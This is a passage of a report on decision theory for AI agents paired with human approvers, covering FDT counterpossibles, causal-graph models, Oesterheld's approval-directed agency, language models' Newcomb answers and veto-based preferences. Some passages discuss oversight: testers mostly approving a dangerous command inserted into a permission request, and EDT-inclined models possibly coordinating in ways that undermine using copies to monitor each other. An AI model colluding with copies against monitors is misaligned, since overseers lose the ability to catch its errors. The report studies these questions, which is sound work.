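Kocurek argues that FDT needs impossible suppositions only on one reading of "the agent's decision algorithm". The phrase "the manager's spending cap" has a similar ambiguity. If the cap is $90,000, it could have been $80,000, even though the number 90,000 could not have been the number 80,000. The numeral "90,000" is a rigid designator, meaning that it stands for the same number in every supposed situation. "The manager's spending cap" usually stands for whatever the cap is in the supposed situation.

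If "the agent's algorithm" always refers to the function that the agent actually runs, supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. But the phrase could instead refer to whatever algorithm the agent runs in the supposed situation. Supposing a different output is then unproblematic, because the agent might have run a different algorithm. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he asks why Yudkowsky and Soares do not have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could have been true even if it is false.

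Kocurek favours CDT but thinks the non-rigid reading is arguably enough to give FDT's supporters the verdicts they want, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had run a different algorithm, a predictor who studied the agent would have studied that algorithm and made a different forecast.

Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings coincide for an agent who meets a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Such an agent is certain that she would still be running the same function even if her algorithm gave a different output. People rarely meet this condition because they cannot observe their own decision-making well enough to know which function describes it. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns their own algorithm from years of therapy or brain scans. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that they would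 use it whatever it recommended. The condition is more reasonable for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code.

An AI with a human approver is a mixed case, which Kocurek does not discuss. The AI might know its own code and be certain what it will propose for a given set of quotes. But it cannot look up the manager's approval rule, and the manager probably could not write that rule down. Since the pair function depends on both their rules, neither the AI nor the manager is likely to know which pair function they compute. Supposing that the pair had chosen otherwise therefore usually means supposing something possible, for example that the manager was stricter than anyone realised.

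The AI can deal with this uncertainty in the ordinary way, and for the human's half of the decision it needs only an estimate of what the human will do. Suppose the predictor models the whole pair, and the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the human approves one-boxing. Proposing one box then has an expected value of 0.8 × $990,000 plus 0.2 × $11,000, or $794,200, compared with $11,000 for proposing two.

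However, if the AI is certain that its code proposes one box, the pair can take both only if the human refuses. Anyone who prefers possible suppositions to impossible ones will therefore put the whole difference on the human, so r will be 1. With a predictor who models only the proposal, taking both is then worth $991,000 and looks better than taking one. But that result arises because the AI knows its own code and not the human's rule, and it has little to do with what the pair ought to do.

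The non-rigid reading also weakens the best argument for regarding the pair as one algorithm, which was that two companies with the same pair function make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma even though their AIs and managers differ. Suppose the companies developed their procedures independently. If the first had hired a stricter manager, its pair function would have been different, but the second company's would not. A company that reasons this way treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. To conclude that both choices would have changed together, one has to suppose something impossible, that the function itself had a different output. The argument for a single algorithm is therefore strongest on the rigid reading, which is the harder one to apply when a person does half the computation.

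### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Schwarz also doubts that impossible suppositions can play the role FDT gives them. Mathematicians do reason from impossible assumptions, for example when they suppose there is a largest prime and derive a contradiction. But they accept every consequence of such an assumption, however absurd. If a follower of FDT did the same in Newcomb's problem, she would have to accept that if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

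A related objection is that an agent who supposes that FDT has a different output presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that FDT does not have that output. The agent would then be certain of some statements but not of what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. Schwarz thinks this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to FDT. The theorem derives expected utility from more basic rules about preference and belief, but it assumes that probabilities remain coherent under a supposition.

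Kocurek replies that the objection mixes the agent's vocabulary with the theorist's. For example, a logician might not accept that "A or not A" holds for every statement A. A theorist can say that this logician gives "A or not A" a probability below 1, using "not" as the logician does. The theorist can also say that "A or not A" has probability 1, using "not" in the classical sense. The two claims don't conflict, because "not" has a different meaning in each.

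The same device works for impossible suppositions. If an agent supposes that A is both true and not true, "A and not A" has probability 1 in the agent's vocabulary and probability 0 in the theorist's. The theorist's version of the probability laws still holds. On this approach, supposing something impossible amounts to reinterpreting the words that describe it. To work out what would follow, the agent considers reasonable reinterpretations that make the supposition true and checks what else is true under them.

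This answers the objection about coherence well, but it leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that this depends on context and admits that the problem of counterpossibles in a sense remains. Some rival accounts use impossible worlds ranked by similarity to the actual one, and others extend causal models to cover mathematical facts. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which rankings or causal graphs bring them the most utility. Work on the logic of such suppositions continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

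Schwarz has another objection, which Kocurek's reply about probability does not address. Supposing that FDT recommends a different act changes what every follower of FDT does in the same situation, whenever and wherever they face it. In Schwarz's example, a man who follows FDT is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT in his position would remain childless and have a better life.

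Supposing that the AI in a pair had chosen otherwise can change more outcomes than supposing that its human approver had. If a thousand companies give the same quotes to the same AI model, supposing that the model's function had a different output changes the proposal at all of them, while supposing that one manager had rejected the contract changes the outcome at only one company. "The pair chose otherwise" could therefore describe a change across an industry or in a single office.

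Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT had given a different answer to one problem should hold its answers to other problems fixed. If not, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem. For example, suppose the purchasing AI had proposed a supplier with no safety certificate. One could treat this as a single exception, or suppose that the AI ignores certificates in general. In the second case, the manager would probably have noticed earlier and started checking certificates, so the approval rule would be different too.

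Supposing that the pair had chosen otherwise could mean supposing that the proposal rule had a different output or that the approval rule did, because either change would make the pair's final action different. A complete theory of counterpossibles could settle what would follow from each supposition, but it would not settle which one to make.

### A separate node for each decision rule

A more promising approach puts the proposal rule and the approval rule in the graph as separate variables. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) do something similar for single agents in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Like Kenton and colleagues, they give each variable's mechanism its own node, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction,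 which explains why the prediction tends to match the choice.

With U for utility, D for the decision, R for the decision rule and O for what the agent observes, the main theories maximise different quantities:

- EDT: E(U | D = d, O = o)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), O = o)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

In the FDT formula, the agent intervenes on the decision rule instead of the decision, and the observation no longer appears. Here r is a decision rule, not the probability in the earlier example.

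Even with the graph, intervening on a rule can mean different things. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which both players run the same source code. Changing an agent's rule could mean physically altering how the code compiles on one machine, which leaves the twin unaffected, or changing how it compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. FDT uses the second meaning, but MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of such an intervention, a difficulty they call FDT's epistemic problem.

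They suggest that a version of EDT that conditions on the decision rule is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only statistics about how agents with different rules have fared, so it avoids impossible suppositions. A company could apply this to purchasing by recording what suppliers charged under various combinations of AI and manager. The company would still have to decide whether to sort the records by the AI's proposal rule, the manager's approval rule or both.

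MacDermott and colleagues consider only problems with a single decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides graphs for several agents, with a decision-rule node for each decision. Arrows between these nodes show that one agent's rule may depend on another's. The arrows can form a loop, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes. An approval procedure can create such a loop, because each party's best rule may depend on the other's.

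A graph for the Newcomb case with an approver could combine the two approaches. Arrows run to the prediction's mechanism from both the proposal rule and the approval rule if the predictor models the pair, but only from the proposal rule if she models only the proposal. Suppose she models only the proposal, the AI proposes one box, and the human approves. Setting the proposal rule to "propose two" reduces the expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000, while setting the approval rule to "reject everything" raises them to $991,000. Both changes make the pair take both boxes, so an instruction to do that doesn't specify a single intervention, although each of these more specific instructions has a definite result.

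The modeller therefore still has to settle the ambiguity before using the graph, by choosing where to intervene. The obvious choice is often whatever the one asking the question can control. An AI deciding what to propose should vary the proposal rule, and a manager deciding what to approve should vary the approval rule. A company designing the whole procedure can vary both. For the pair, no choice is equally obvious unless someone can set both rules together.

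*Embedded Agency* points out a similar assumption in ordinary decision problems. Anyone who describes a problem and then asks how different agents would do in it has already divided the world into an environment and a gap where the agent goes. Most of the difficulty is in making that division. With an approval procedure, one can leave the gap for the AI, the human or both, and that choice determines what counts as the pair choosing otherwise.

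More precise models can make it easier to see which assumption a conclusion depends on. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations to define EDT and CDT unambiguously. Sjölander then judges a decision theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a population, for instance through education. To apply that test to approval procedures, one would have to specify whether to enforce the theory on the AIs, the approvers or both.

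Hammond and colleagues also distinguish interventions by when they happen. If an intervention comes before the other agents have settled on their rules, and they know about it, they can adapt. If it comes afterward, they carry on as before. In the main example, a worker chooses whether to go to university and an automated hiring system chooses whether to offer the worker a job. If each responds as well as possible to the other, there are three kinds of equilibrium, worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the worker. Learning that the worker went to university rules out the first kind, leaving an expected payoff of 4 or 3.5. Learning that the worker's rule is always to go leaves only 3.5. A question about a game may therefore have more than one answer.

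The timing can matter just as much for a pair. Suppose that the predictor models the whole pair, the AI's rule has always been to propose two boxes, and the human's rule has always been to refuse one-boxing. If only the AI's rule changes, to proposing one box, the pair still wins $11,000. If the human learns of the change and starts to approve one-boxing, the pair wins $990,000.

To say whether the human would adapt in this way, the modeller has to specify how the human chooses. Hammond and colleagues require such an assumption for every decision in the graph. A human who chooses an approval rule for its effect on the prediction would approve one-boxing, while one who treats the contents of the boxes as fixed would keep refusing. The pair's expected payoff if the AI had proposed one box therefore depends on the human's decision theory as well as the AI's.

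## What happens when the AI and the human follow different decision theories

If an AI follows EDT and its approver follows CDT, it is not obvious which theory describes what the pair does. The closest published result is about a slightly different arrangement, in which an overseer scores an AI's actions instead of approving or rejecting them. In that arrangement, either theory can prevail, depending on what the overseer looks at before scoring.

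The arrangement comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes it using a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything in practice, because Arthur only needs to estimate his ratings. The ratings are for actions rather than outcomes, though Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences.

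Christiano thinks one advantage of approval-directed AI is that its designers don't have to commit to a decision theory in advance. An AI that pursues a fixed goal might never correct a bad decision theory. An approval-directed AI in an unforeseen situation does whatever its overseer most approves of, so the overseer can settle the question when it comes up. This assumes that the overseer's theory will determine what the AI does, which is true only under certain conditions.

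### Scoring the outcome and scoring the act

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, works out those conditions with a causal model. With some letters changed for readability, its variables are:

- A is the agent's action.
- H is the history of the environment. One part of it may influence the agent, and the agent's action may influence another part.
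- O is what the overseer observes of that history.
- K is extra information about how to score, which only the overseer has.
- R is the score. The agent wants to make it as high as possible.
- U is the value of the history H by the designer's preferences.

The overseer sees the action and also knows everything the agent knows. The score is the overseer's estimate of U, which the overseer can calculate in two ways. Lower-case letters stand for particular values:

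- EDT scoring: r = E(U | k, a, o)
- CDT scoring: r = E(U | k, do(a), o)

As in the earlier formulas, do(a) marks an intervention, so CDT scoring ignores what the action reveals about the past. Once the agent has acted, even a follower of CDT agrees that the first formula estimates more accurately how well things went. But the agent will choose whatever scores best, so an overseer who wants it to choose as CDT recommends has to use the second formula and knowingly give a less accurate score.

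The agent also has two ways to maximise its score. Under EDT it picks the action with the highest E(R | a), and under CDT the action with the highest E(R | do(a)).

Oesterheld then compares two extreme cases. In one, the overseer observes so much of the outcome that knowing the action adds nothing to the estimate of U. In the other, the overseer's observations add nothing, and the score depends on the action and K alone. Each case allows four combinations of theories:

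| Overseer scores from | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory that describes the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| Outcome | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| Outcome | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| Outcome | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| Act alone | CDT | EDT | EDT |
| Act alone | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| Act alone | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| Act alone | EDT | CDT | CDT |

The agent's theory prevails in the first four rows and the overseer's in the last four.

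For an example of the first kind, take a CDT agent whose EDT overseer sees the outcome. The agent values an action at:

E(R | do(a)) = the sum over k and o of P(k, o | do(a)) × E(U | k, a, o)

= the sum over k and o of P(k, o | do(a)) × E(U | k, do(a), o)

= E(U | do(a)).

The second line follows because, once the overseer has seen the outcome, their estimate is the same whether the action counts as evidence or as an intervention. The third line uses the law of total expectation, by which the average of someone's estimates over everything they might learn equals their estimate without that information. The result is what a CDT agent would maximise if it cared about U directly.

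For the second kind, take an EDT agent whose CDT overseer sees only the act:

E(R | a) = the sum over k of P(k | a) × E(U | k, do(a))

= the sum over k of P(k | do(a)) × E(U | k, do(a))

= E(U | do(a)).

The second line follows because K does not depend on the action, so its probabilities are the same either way. The agent reasons by EDT throughout and still does what CDT recommends.

### Newcomb's problem with an overseer

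Oesterheld illustrates the two cases with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In the first version, the overseer sees how much money the agent has made. An EDT agent values taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent takes both, as usual. The overseer's decision theory is irrelevant because the overseer only has to count the money.

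In the second version, someone secretly invests the winnings in whatever the overseer values, so the overseer can judge only from the agent's choice. An EDT overseer gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. A CDT agent therefore takes one box, because its choice causes the higher score even though it doesn't cause the million to be there. If the overseer instead uses CDT and thinks box B is as likely to be full as empty, one box scores 500,000 and two boxes score 501,000, so even an EDT agent takes both.

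Real overseers often judge partly from the act and partly from the outcome. Oesterheld does not prove anything about such mixtures, but a simple example shows that the two theories need not have equal influence. Suppose the overseer sees the winnings with probability s, whatever the agent chooses, and otherwise scores from the choice alone. With a CDT agent and an EDT overseer, taking one box lowers the expected score by 1,000 if the overseer sees the money and raises it by 799,000 if not, so the agent takes one box unless s is above 99.875%. With the theories swapped, the agent takes one box whenever s is above 0.125%. In both cases the agent takes one box for nearly all values of s, because the two options differ by $799,000 according to EDT and by only $1,000 according to CDT.

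The result covers only a single decision, which may be the choice of a policy, by an agent that already has a model of the world. It applies only to CDT and EDT, and the proofs require both parties to calculate some form of expected utility. The model also excludes the logical dependence between two copies' choices that FDT relies on. Oesterheld suggests adding a node for the output of the shared algorithm and treating it as a common cause of both choices, in which case the proofs carry over. If logical links are instead treated as a separate kind of arrow, Oesterheld expects similar results but does not prove them.

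### Approval before the act

A human who approves or rejects an action before it happens resembles Oesterheld's overseer who scores from the act alone, because there is no outcome to look at yet. If designers want the overseer's theory to govern, Oesterheld advises having the overseer score before observing anything new about the world, and an approval procedure does this automatically. By analogy, the human's theory should govern the pair, though Oesterheld does not discuss this case.

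The analogy is imperfect because a score ranks all the options, while the approver only accepts or rejects proposals. When several actions would be acceptable, the AI can use its own decision theory to choose among them.

Suppose an AI and a manager face Newcomb's problem and both want the pair to win as much money as possible. The predictor forecasts the AI's proposal with 90% accuracy, and if the manager rejects the proposal, the pair leaves both boxes and receives a fixed sum. The manager sees the proposal before deciding and can treat it as evidence about what the predictor did. Approving has an expected payoff of $900,000 if the AI proposed one box and $101,000 if it proposed two. A manager who follows CDT and one who follows EDT calculate the same figures, because the manager's verdict has no connection with the forecast.

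If the fixed sum is $50,000, the manager approves either proposal, so the AI decides the outcome. It proposes one box if it follows EDT or FDT, and two if it follows CDT. If the fixed sum is $500,000, the manager approves only one-boxing, so the pair never takes both boxes, but the AI's theory still matters. An AI that follows EDT proposes one box, which it values at $900,000. An AI that follows CDT proposes two boxes if it thinks the chance that box B is already full is below one half, because the manager will then reject the proposal and the pair will get the $500,000.

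The manager might instead want to judge the AI's proposals by CDT, as Oesterheld's CDT overseer does, ignoring what a proposal reveals about the forecast. With even odds that box B is full, the two proposals are then worth $500,000 and $501,000. The manager can approve one and refuse the other only if the fixed sum falls between those values. A refusal can enforce two-boxing if the fallback is to take both boxes, as in the earlier version of the problem where the AI proposes and the human may refuse. How much the human's theory affects the outcome therefore depends heavily on the fallback.

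Whether the AI's decision theory matters also depends on what the AI cares about. Oesterheld's agent cares only about its score. An AI that cared only about approval would propose whatever was most likely to get a signature. CDT and EDT would usually agree on what that was, because a proposal affects the verdict causally. If several proposals were certain to pass, the AI would have no reason to prefer one and would choose by habit or chance. Its decision theory matters in the $50,000 case because it also cares about the money.

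The warning about all-or-nothing ratings in Christiano's essay also applies to human approval. In the example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives over it, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because that is 99% likely to be the best action. The remedies given on Arbital are to penalise risky behaviour or to make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. A real veto works better than a hypothetical rating in this example, because a manager who knows the bridge will collapse can refuse. But if the manager knows no more than the AI, the AI can't learn from a bare "approve" or "reject" whether a mistake would be serious or trivial.

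A manager who wanted their own decision theory to determine the choice could ask the AI for a full list of options and approve only the one they rank highest. This requires the AI to list the options honestly and the manager to know what the AI knows. Oesterheld assumes the overseer has this knowledge, but people who supervise AI agents often don't.

### How people answer Newcomb's problem

Philosophers lean towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, according to Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, but few approvers are philosophers, and the evidence on other people is less consistent.

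*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older sets of answers to Newcomb's problem. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem chose one box. So did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment and 65% of 40 participants in a 1992 experiment, where the predictor was a computer program working from a database.

The paper adds two experiments in which a game-show host offers $1,000 and a machine has already paid $1 million to anyone it predicted would refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Most people refused in the first experiment (84 of 99), but most took the $1,000 in the second (61 of 92).

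The wording had barely changed. The second version explained that the machine used information collected before the show, and its comprehension questions covered what happens when the machine is wrong as well as when it is right. The researchers also recruited participants from a different website. They think the extra questions probably mattered most, by drawing attention to the fact that the money is either there or not. Both samples leave out about 71% of the original participants, who failed checks on attention or understanding, so neither represents the public well.

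People who take both boxes may not be following CDT either. Causal decision theorists typically say they would be delighted to learn that they had taken only one box, since they would then probably be rich, but that this is no reason to take only one. Of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment, only 5 said they would prefer to learn that they had refused the $1,000 and taken one box.

A typical approver may therefore have no settled decision theory that could conflict with the AI's. If two extra questions can change which option most people choose, the wording of a proposal might too. The AI usually writes the proposal, so it may influence, even unintentionally, whether the approver's verdict resembles what CDT or EDT would recommend.

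### How language models answer it

Language models mostly favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published the set of questions now known as DTBench and found that models with a better grasp of decision theory agreed with EDT more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Agreement with EDT also rose when the models spent longer on their answers.

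"EDT" may be the wrong label for this tendency, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT gives the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gives the same answer as CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. No expert had checked what FDT recommends in these cases, and the model may have suspected that it was taking a test.

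*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal check from early 2026 in which seven leading models all chose one box. A second version reduced the possible prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one box is then worth about $991 and two boxes about $1,010 under EDT or FDT, so both theories recommend two boxes, as CDT does. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated roughly these figures and still chose one box. One-boxing would be right under EDT or FDT only if the predictor were more than 99.95% accurate, so some of the models that kept choosing one box may have learned the famous answer without the reasoning behind it.

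A model's choices in games are more direct evidence of its decision theory than its opinions about famous problems. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff, not the other player's welfare. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but never cooperated when similarity was higher than 80%. GPT-4o's choices looked close to random throughout. These rates are rough because each setting had only 10 trials, but the differences between models are large. A company that replaces one AI model with another may therefore unintentionally change the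 decision theory that the human approver is paired with.

Training can change it too. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn an average reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest average. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the predictor expected that and 0 otherwise, while taking both pays 15 or 5 in the same two cases. Whatever the agent's current habits, taking both pays 5 more than taking one. An agent that keeps trying each option learns this, so it can settle only on taking both boxes, even though it would earn 10 by reliably taking one and earns 5 by reliably taking both. Such an agent learns from outcomes, as in the half of Oesterheld's table where the agent's theory prevails, and ends up behaving as CDT recommends.

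*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a similar effect in a language model. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each attempt by how well its choice did against the other attempts in the same batch. Since a single attempt cannot change the others, defectors always did at least as well as the batch average, and training favoured them. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, including in abstract discussion. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 attempts. The researchers designed the training to produce the effect cheaply, and they don't know how strong it would be in commercial training.

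Mismatched pairs are therefore probably common, although how common depends on how Newcomb's problem is worded. If a one-boxing model had an approver like the participants in the public experiments, the two would disagree about the problem 15% of the time with the first wording and 66% with the second.

### What approval rates reveal

A mismatch affects the pair's behaviour only if the approver sometimes says no. The best published figures on how often this happens come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

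A 97% approval rate is consistent with very different approval rules, so it doesn't show that the AI's rule determines almost all of the pair's individual commands. Some users may approve without reading. Others may read everything but rarely object, because most commands are routine and any sensible approver would allow them. In a third group, the AI may have learned what its user accepts and stopped proposing anything else. The user's approval rule then shapes every proposal, even though the user rarely has to reject one.

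One can distinguish these possibilities by checking what happens when the AI proposes something it normally would not. Anthropic reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. For most of these testers, the AI's proposal would have determined what the pair did, at least for that command.

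The testers were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. When that check is on, another piece of software usually approves each action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to the system card, models inclined towards EDT may be better at cooperating with each other without communicating, which could make it harder to use models to monitor copies of themselves.

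Approval rates also don't measure other forms of control. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced Claude Code users approved fewer steps individually than new users but interrupted more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. A user who lets the AI work and intervenes when something looks wrong has already seen part of the outcome. By Oesterheld's analysis, this should give the AI's decision theory more influence than approval in advance would.

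None of these figures directly measures whose decision theory determines a pair's actions. Situations like Newcomb's problem are probably a tiny share of what a programming agent encounters, so a user could approve 97% of all requests and still reject every proposal on which CDT and EDT disagree. A better test would keep the same approver, replace an AI that follows EDT with one that follows CDT, and give both pairs the same problems involving predictors. The AI's theory would be determining the pair's final actions if they changed along with the AI, and the approver's theory would be if they stayed the same while rejections increased.

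## Whether a right of veto leaves the pair with consistent preferences

Suppose now that the AI cares only about price, while the manager cares first about reliability and only then about price. Each can block what the other wants, because nothing changes unless the AI proposes it and the manager approves it.

Expected utility theory requires preferences to be complete and transitive. A decision-maker's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them equally. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If the agent and the approver can each veto an option, the pair can easily have incomplete preferences, though this largely depends on what happens after a rejection.

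### Two vetoes and three contracts

The company buys its chairs from supplier A for $90,000 a year. Supplier B charges $84,000. Supplier A also offers a discounted contract, A+, at $87,000, but only to customers it wins back from B. The AI ranks the contracts by price, so it puts B first, A+ second and A last. The manager trusts A more than B and ranks A+ first, A second and B last.

The current contract, with A, renews unless the AI and the manager agree on a change. When the AI proposes switching to B, the manager refuses. If the company were already with B, the manager would welcome a switch to A+, but the AI would not propose it, because B is cheaper. The company therefore stays with A, although the AI and the manager both prefer A+.

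In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) describes systems like this as committees that must agree unanimously to any change. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. The pair has no ranking of A and B, which is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap A for B if B became slightly cheaper, but the manager would still refuse B if its price fell by another $100.

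Such a committee's choices also depend on its history. Two companies could have identical AIs and identical managers, and years later one might still buy from A and the other from B, because each started with that supplier. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which can be efficient without a utility function of its own, because its behaviour depends on how much wealth each trader has gained or lost.

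Wentworth also argues the converse, that any system with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences can be described as a unanimous committee whose members each have a complete ranking. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the three contracts. An observer therefore cannot infer from gaps in a system's preferences that it contains two agents, since one undecided person could have the same gaps. But if a pair's preferences required three members, complete rankings for the AI and the manager could not account for them. Someone else, such as the legal department, might also have a veto.

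The vetoes do protect the pair from exploitation. Philosophers often defend the requirements of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments, which try to show that an agent who violates a requirement would sometimes pay for something it could have kept for free (Gustafsson, *Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022). Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* how this could happen to an agent that swaps freely between unranked options. With the three contracts, it could trade B for A, pay ten cents to turn A into A+, trade A+ for B, and start again. The purchasing pair would never complete this cycle, because the AI would object to giving up B. But the vetoes also prevent the pair from getting A+.

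### Trading away the vetoes

Wentworth later came to think that a committee would not pass up such gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members have a reason to give up some of their vetoes by contract. The manager could promise to approve the switch to B, and the AI could promise to propose A+ once the company has switched. The company would end up with A+, which both prefer to A. The contract would also complete the pair's preferences, with A+ first, B second and A last.

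The bargain is harder to reach if one member's concession might be needed more often than the other's. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. Suppose the company has 100 branches, 60 with A and 40 with B. Every branch with A can switch to B, and then every branch with B can switch to A+. If both members use their vetoes, nothing changes. Under the contract, the manager approves all 60 switches to B, and the AI then proposes A+ for 60 of the 100 branches, picked at random. The company still has 40 branches with B, but the other 60 now have A+ instead of A, so both members gain, however strongly they feel about B.

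A similar trick works whenever a committee ranks two options but ranks neither against some third option. One cannot treat such gaps as ties, because if A tied with B and B tied with A+, then A would have to tie with A+, but both members prefer A+. Wentworth and Lorell show that if the preferences contain no such trio, one can treat the remaining gaps as ties and describe the committee with a utility function. They conclude that a committee must act like a utility maximiser if it avoids dominated strategies, which leave every member worse off than an available alternative would.

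They acknowledge some awkward assumptions. The members look only one swap ahead when trading but plan for the future when they sign the contract. This makes more sense if a designer sets the rules in advance, as a company might when it configures the AI and instructs the manager. The members must also agree on how likely each offer is. If the manager thinks that supplier A rarely offers its discount and the AI thinks it often does, there may be no lottery that both would accept, although bets or insurance between them might help.

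### Planning ahead without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an agent must maximise utility to avoid dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that might be false. Wentworth and Lorell's committee considers each swap on its own, whereas Thornley suggests comparing whole sequences of swaps. The agent rules out a sequence if another available one leads to a result at least as good by every measure it cares about and better by at least one, then picks freely from the rest. An agent that knows it can reach A+ through B will not stay with A, but it still need not rank A+ against B.

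Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule of this kind and proves that an agent following it never chooses a plan that is worse by its own preferences than another available plan. The rule also never requires the agent to choose against a preference. The result covers versions of Newcomb's problem in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Thornley and Petersen are both interested in incomplete preferences because such preferences might help in designing AI systems that let people shut them down.

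Petersen argues that an agent following such a rule does not gradually fill in its missing preferences. If it did, Wentworth and Lorell could still be right in practice. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may walk towards the hay, and an onlooker can then predict where it will end up, but the mule never preferred hay. Petersen also considers agents that are unaware of some of their future choices. Suppose options fall into classes, and the agent ranks each option against the others in its class but not against those outside it. Then at least one option in each class stays open, provided that chance events play no part. The three contracts form two classes, one containing A and A+ and the other only B, so A+ and B both stay open.

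In a comment on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objects that the agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. This is a serious objection for an observer, because a company that carries out a single plan looks just like a utility maximiser. The incompleteness would show only if companies with the same AI, manager and starting contract ended up with different suppliers.

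A more basic difficulty is that these rules are for one agent, and a pair cannot simply adopt them. Once the company is with B, the pair has no preference between staying and moving to A+, so the rules allow the move, but the AI prefers to stay. A manager who expects the AI to stay with B will never approve the first step. The rules also allow the pair to switch to B and stay there, because no available contract is better than B for both members. Yet B is the manager's least preferred contract, and the veto is meant to prevent such results.

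A simple remedy is for the AI to propose both steps as a single plan. The manager then compares A+ with A, and both parties prefer A+. The remedy works only if approval commits the AI to the second step, for example because other software carries out the approved plan without consulting the AI again.

Without such a commitment, the outcome may depend on the AI's decision theory. An AI that weighs only the causal consequences of its next proposal will stay with B once it gets there. An AI that follows UDT chooses a policy in advance. Suppose the manager forecasts whether the AI will return from B and approves the switch only if the forecast is a return. Compared with A, A+ saves $3,000 and B saves $6,000. If the forecast is correct with probability p, a policy of returning saves $3,000 × p on average, and a policy of staying saves $6,000 × (1 − p). The AI therefore adopts the policy of returning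 if p is above 2/3. Petersen notes that AI alignment researchers often discuss sticking to an earlier plan under the name "updatelessness".

### Choices with a fixed fallback

The pair's preferences have gaps partly because the fallback changes whenever the contract does. If the fallback stays the same, the pair can behave much more consistently. The following derivation is original to this report.

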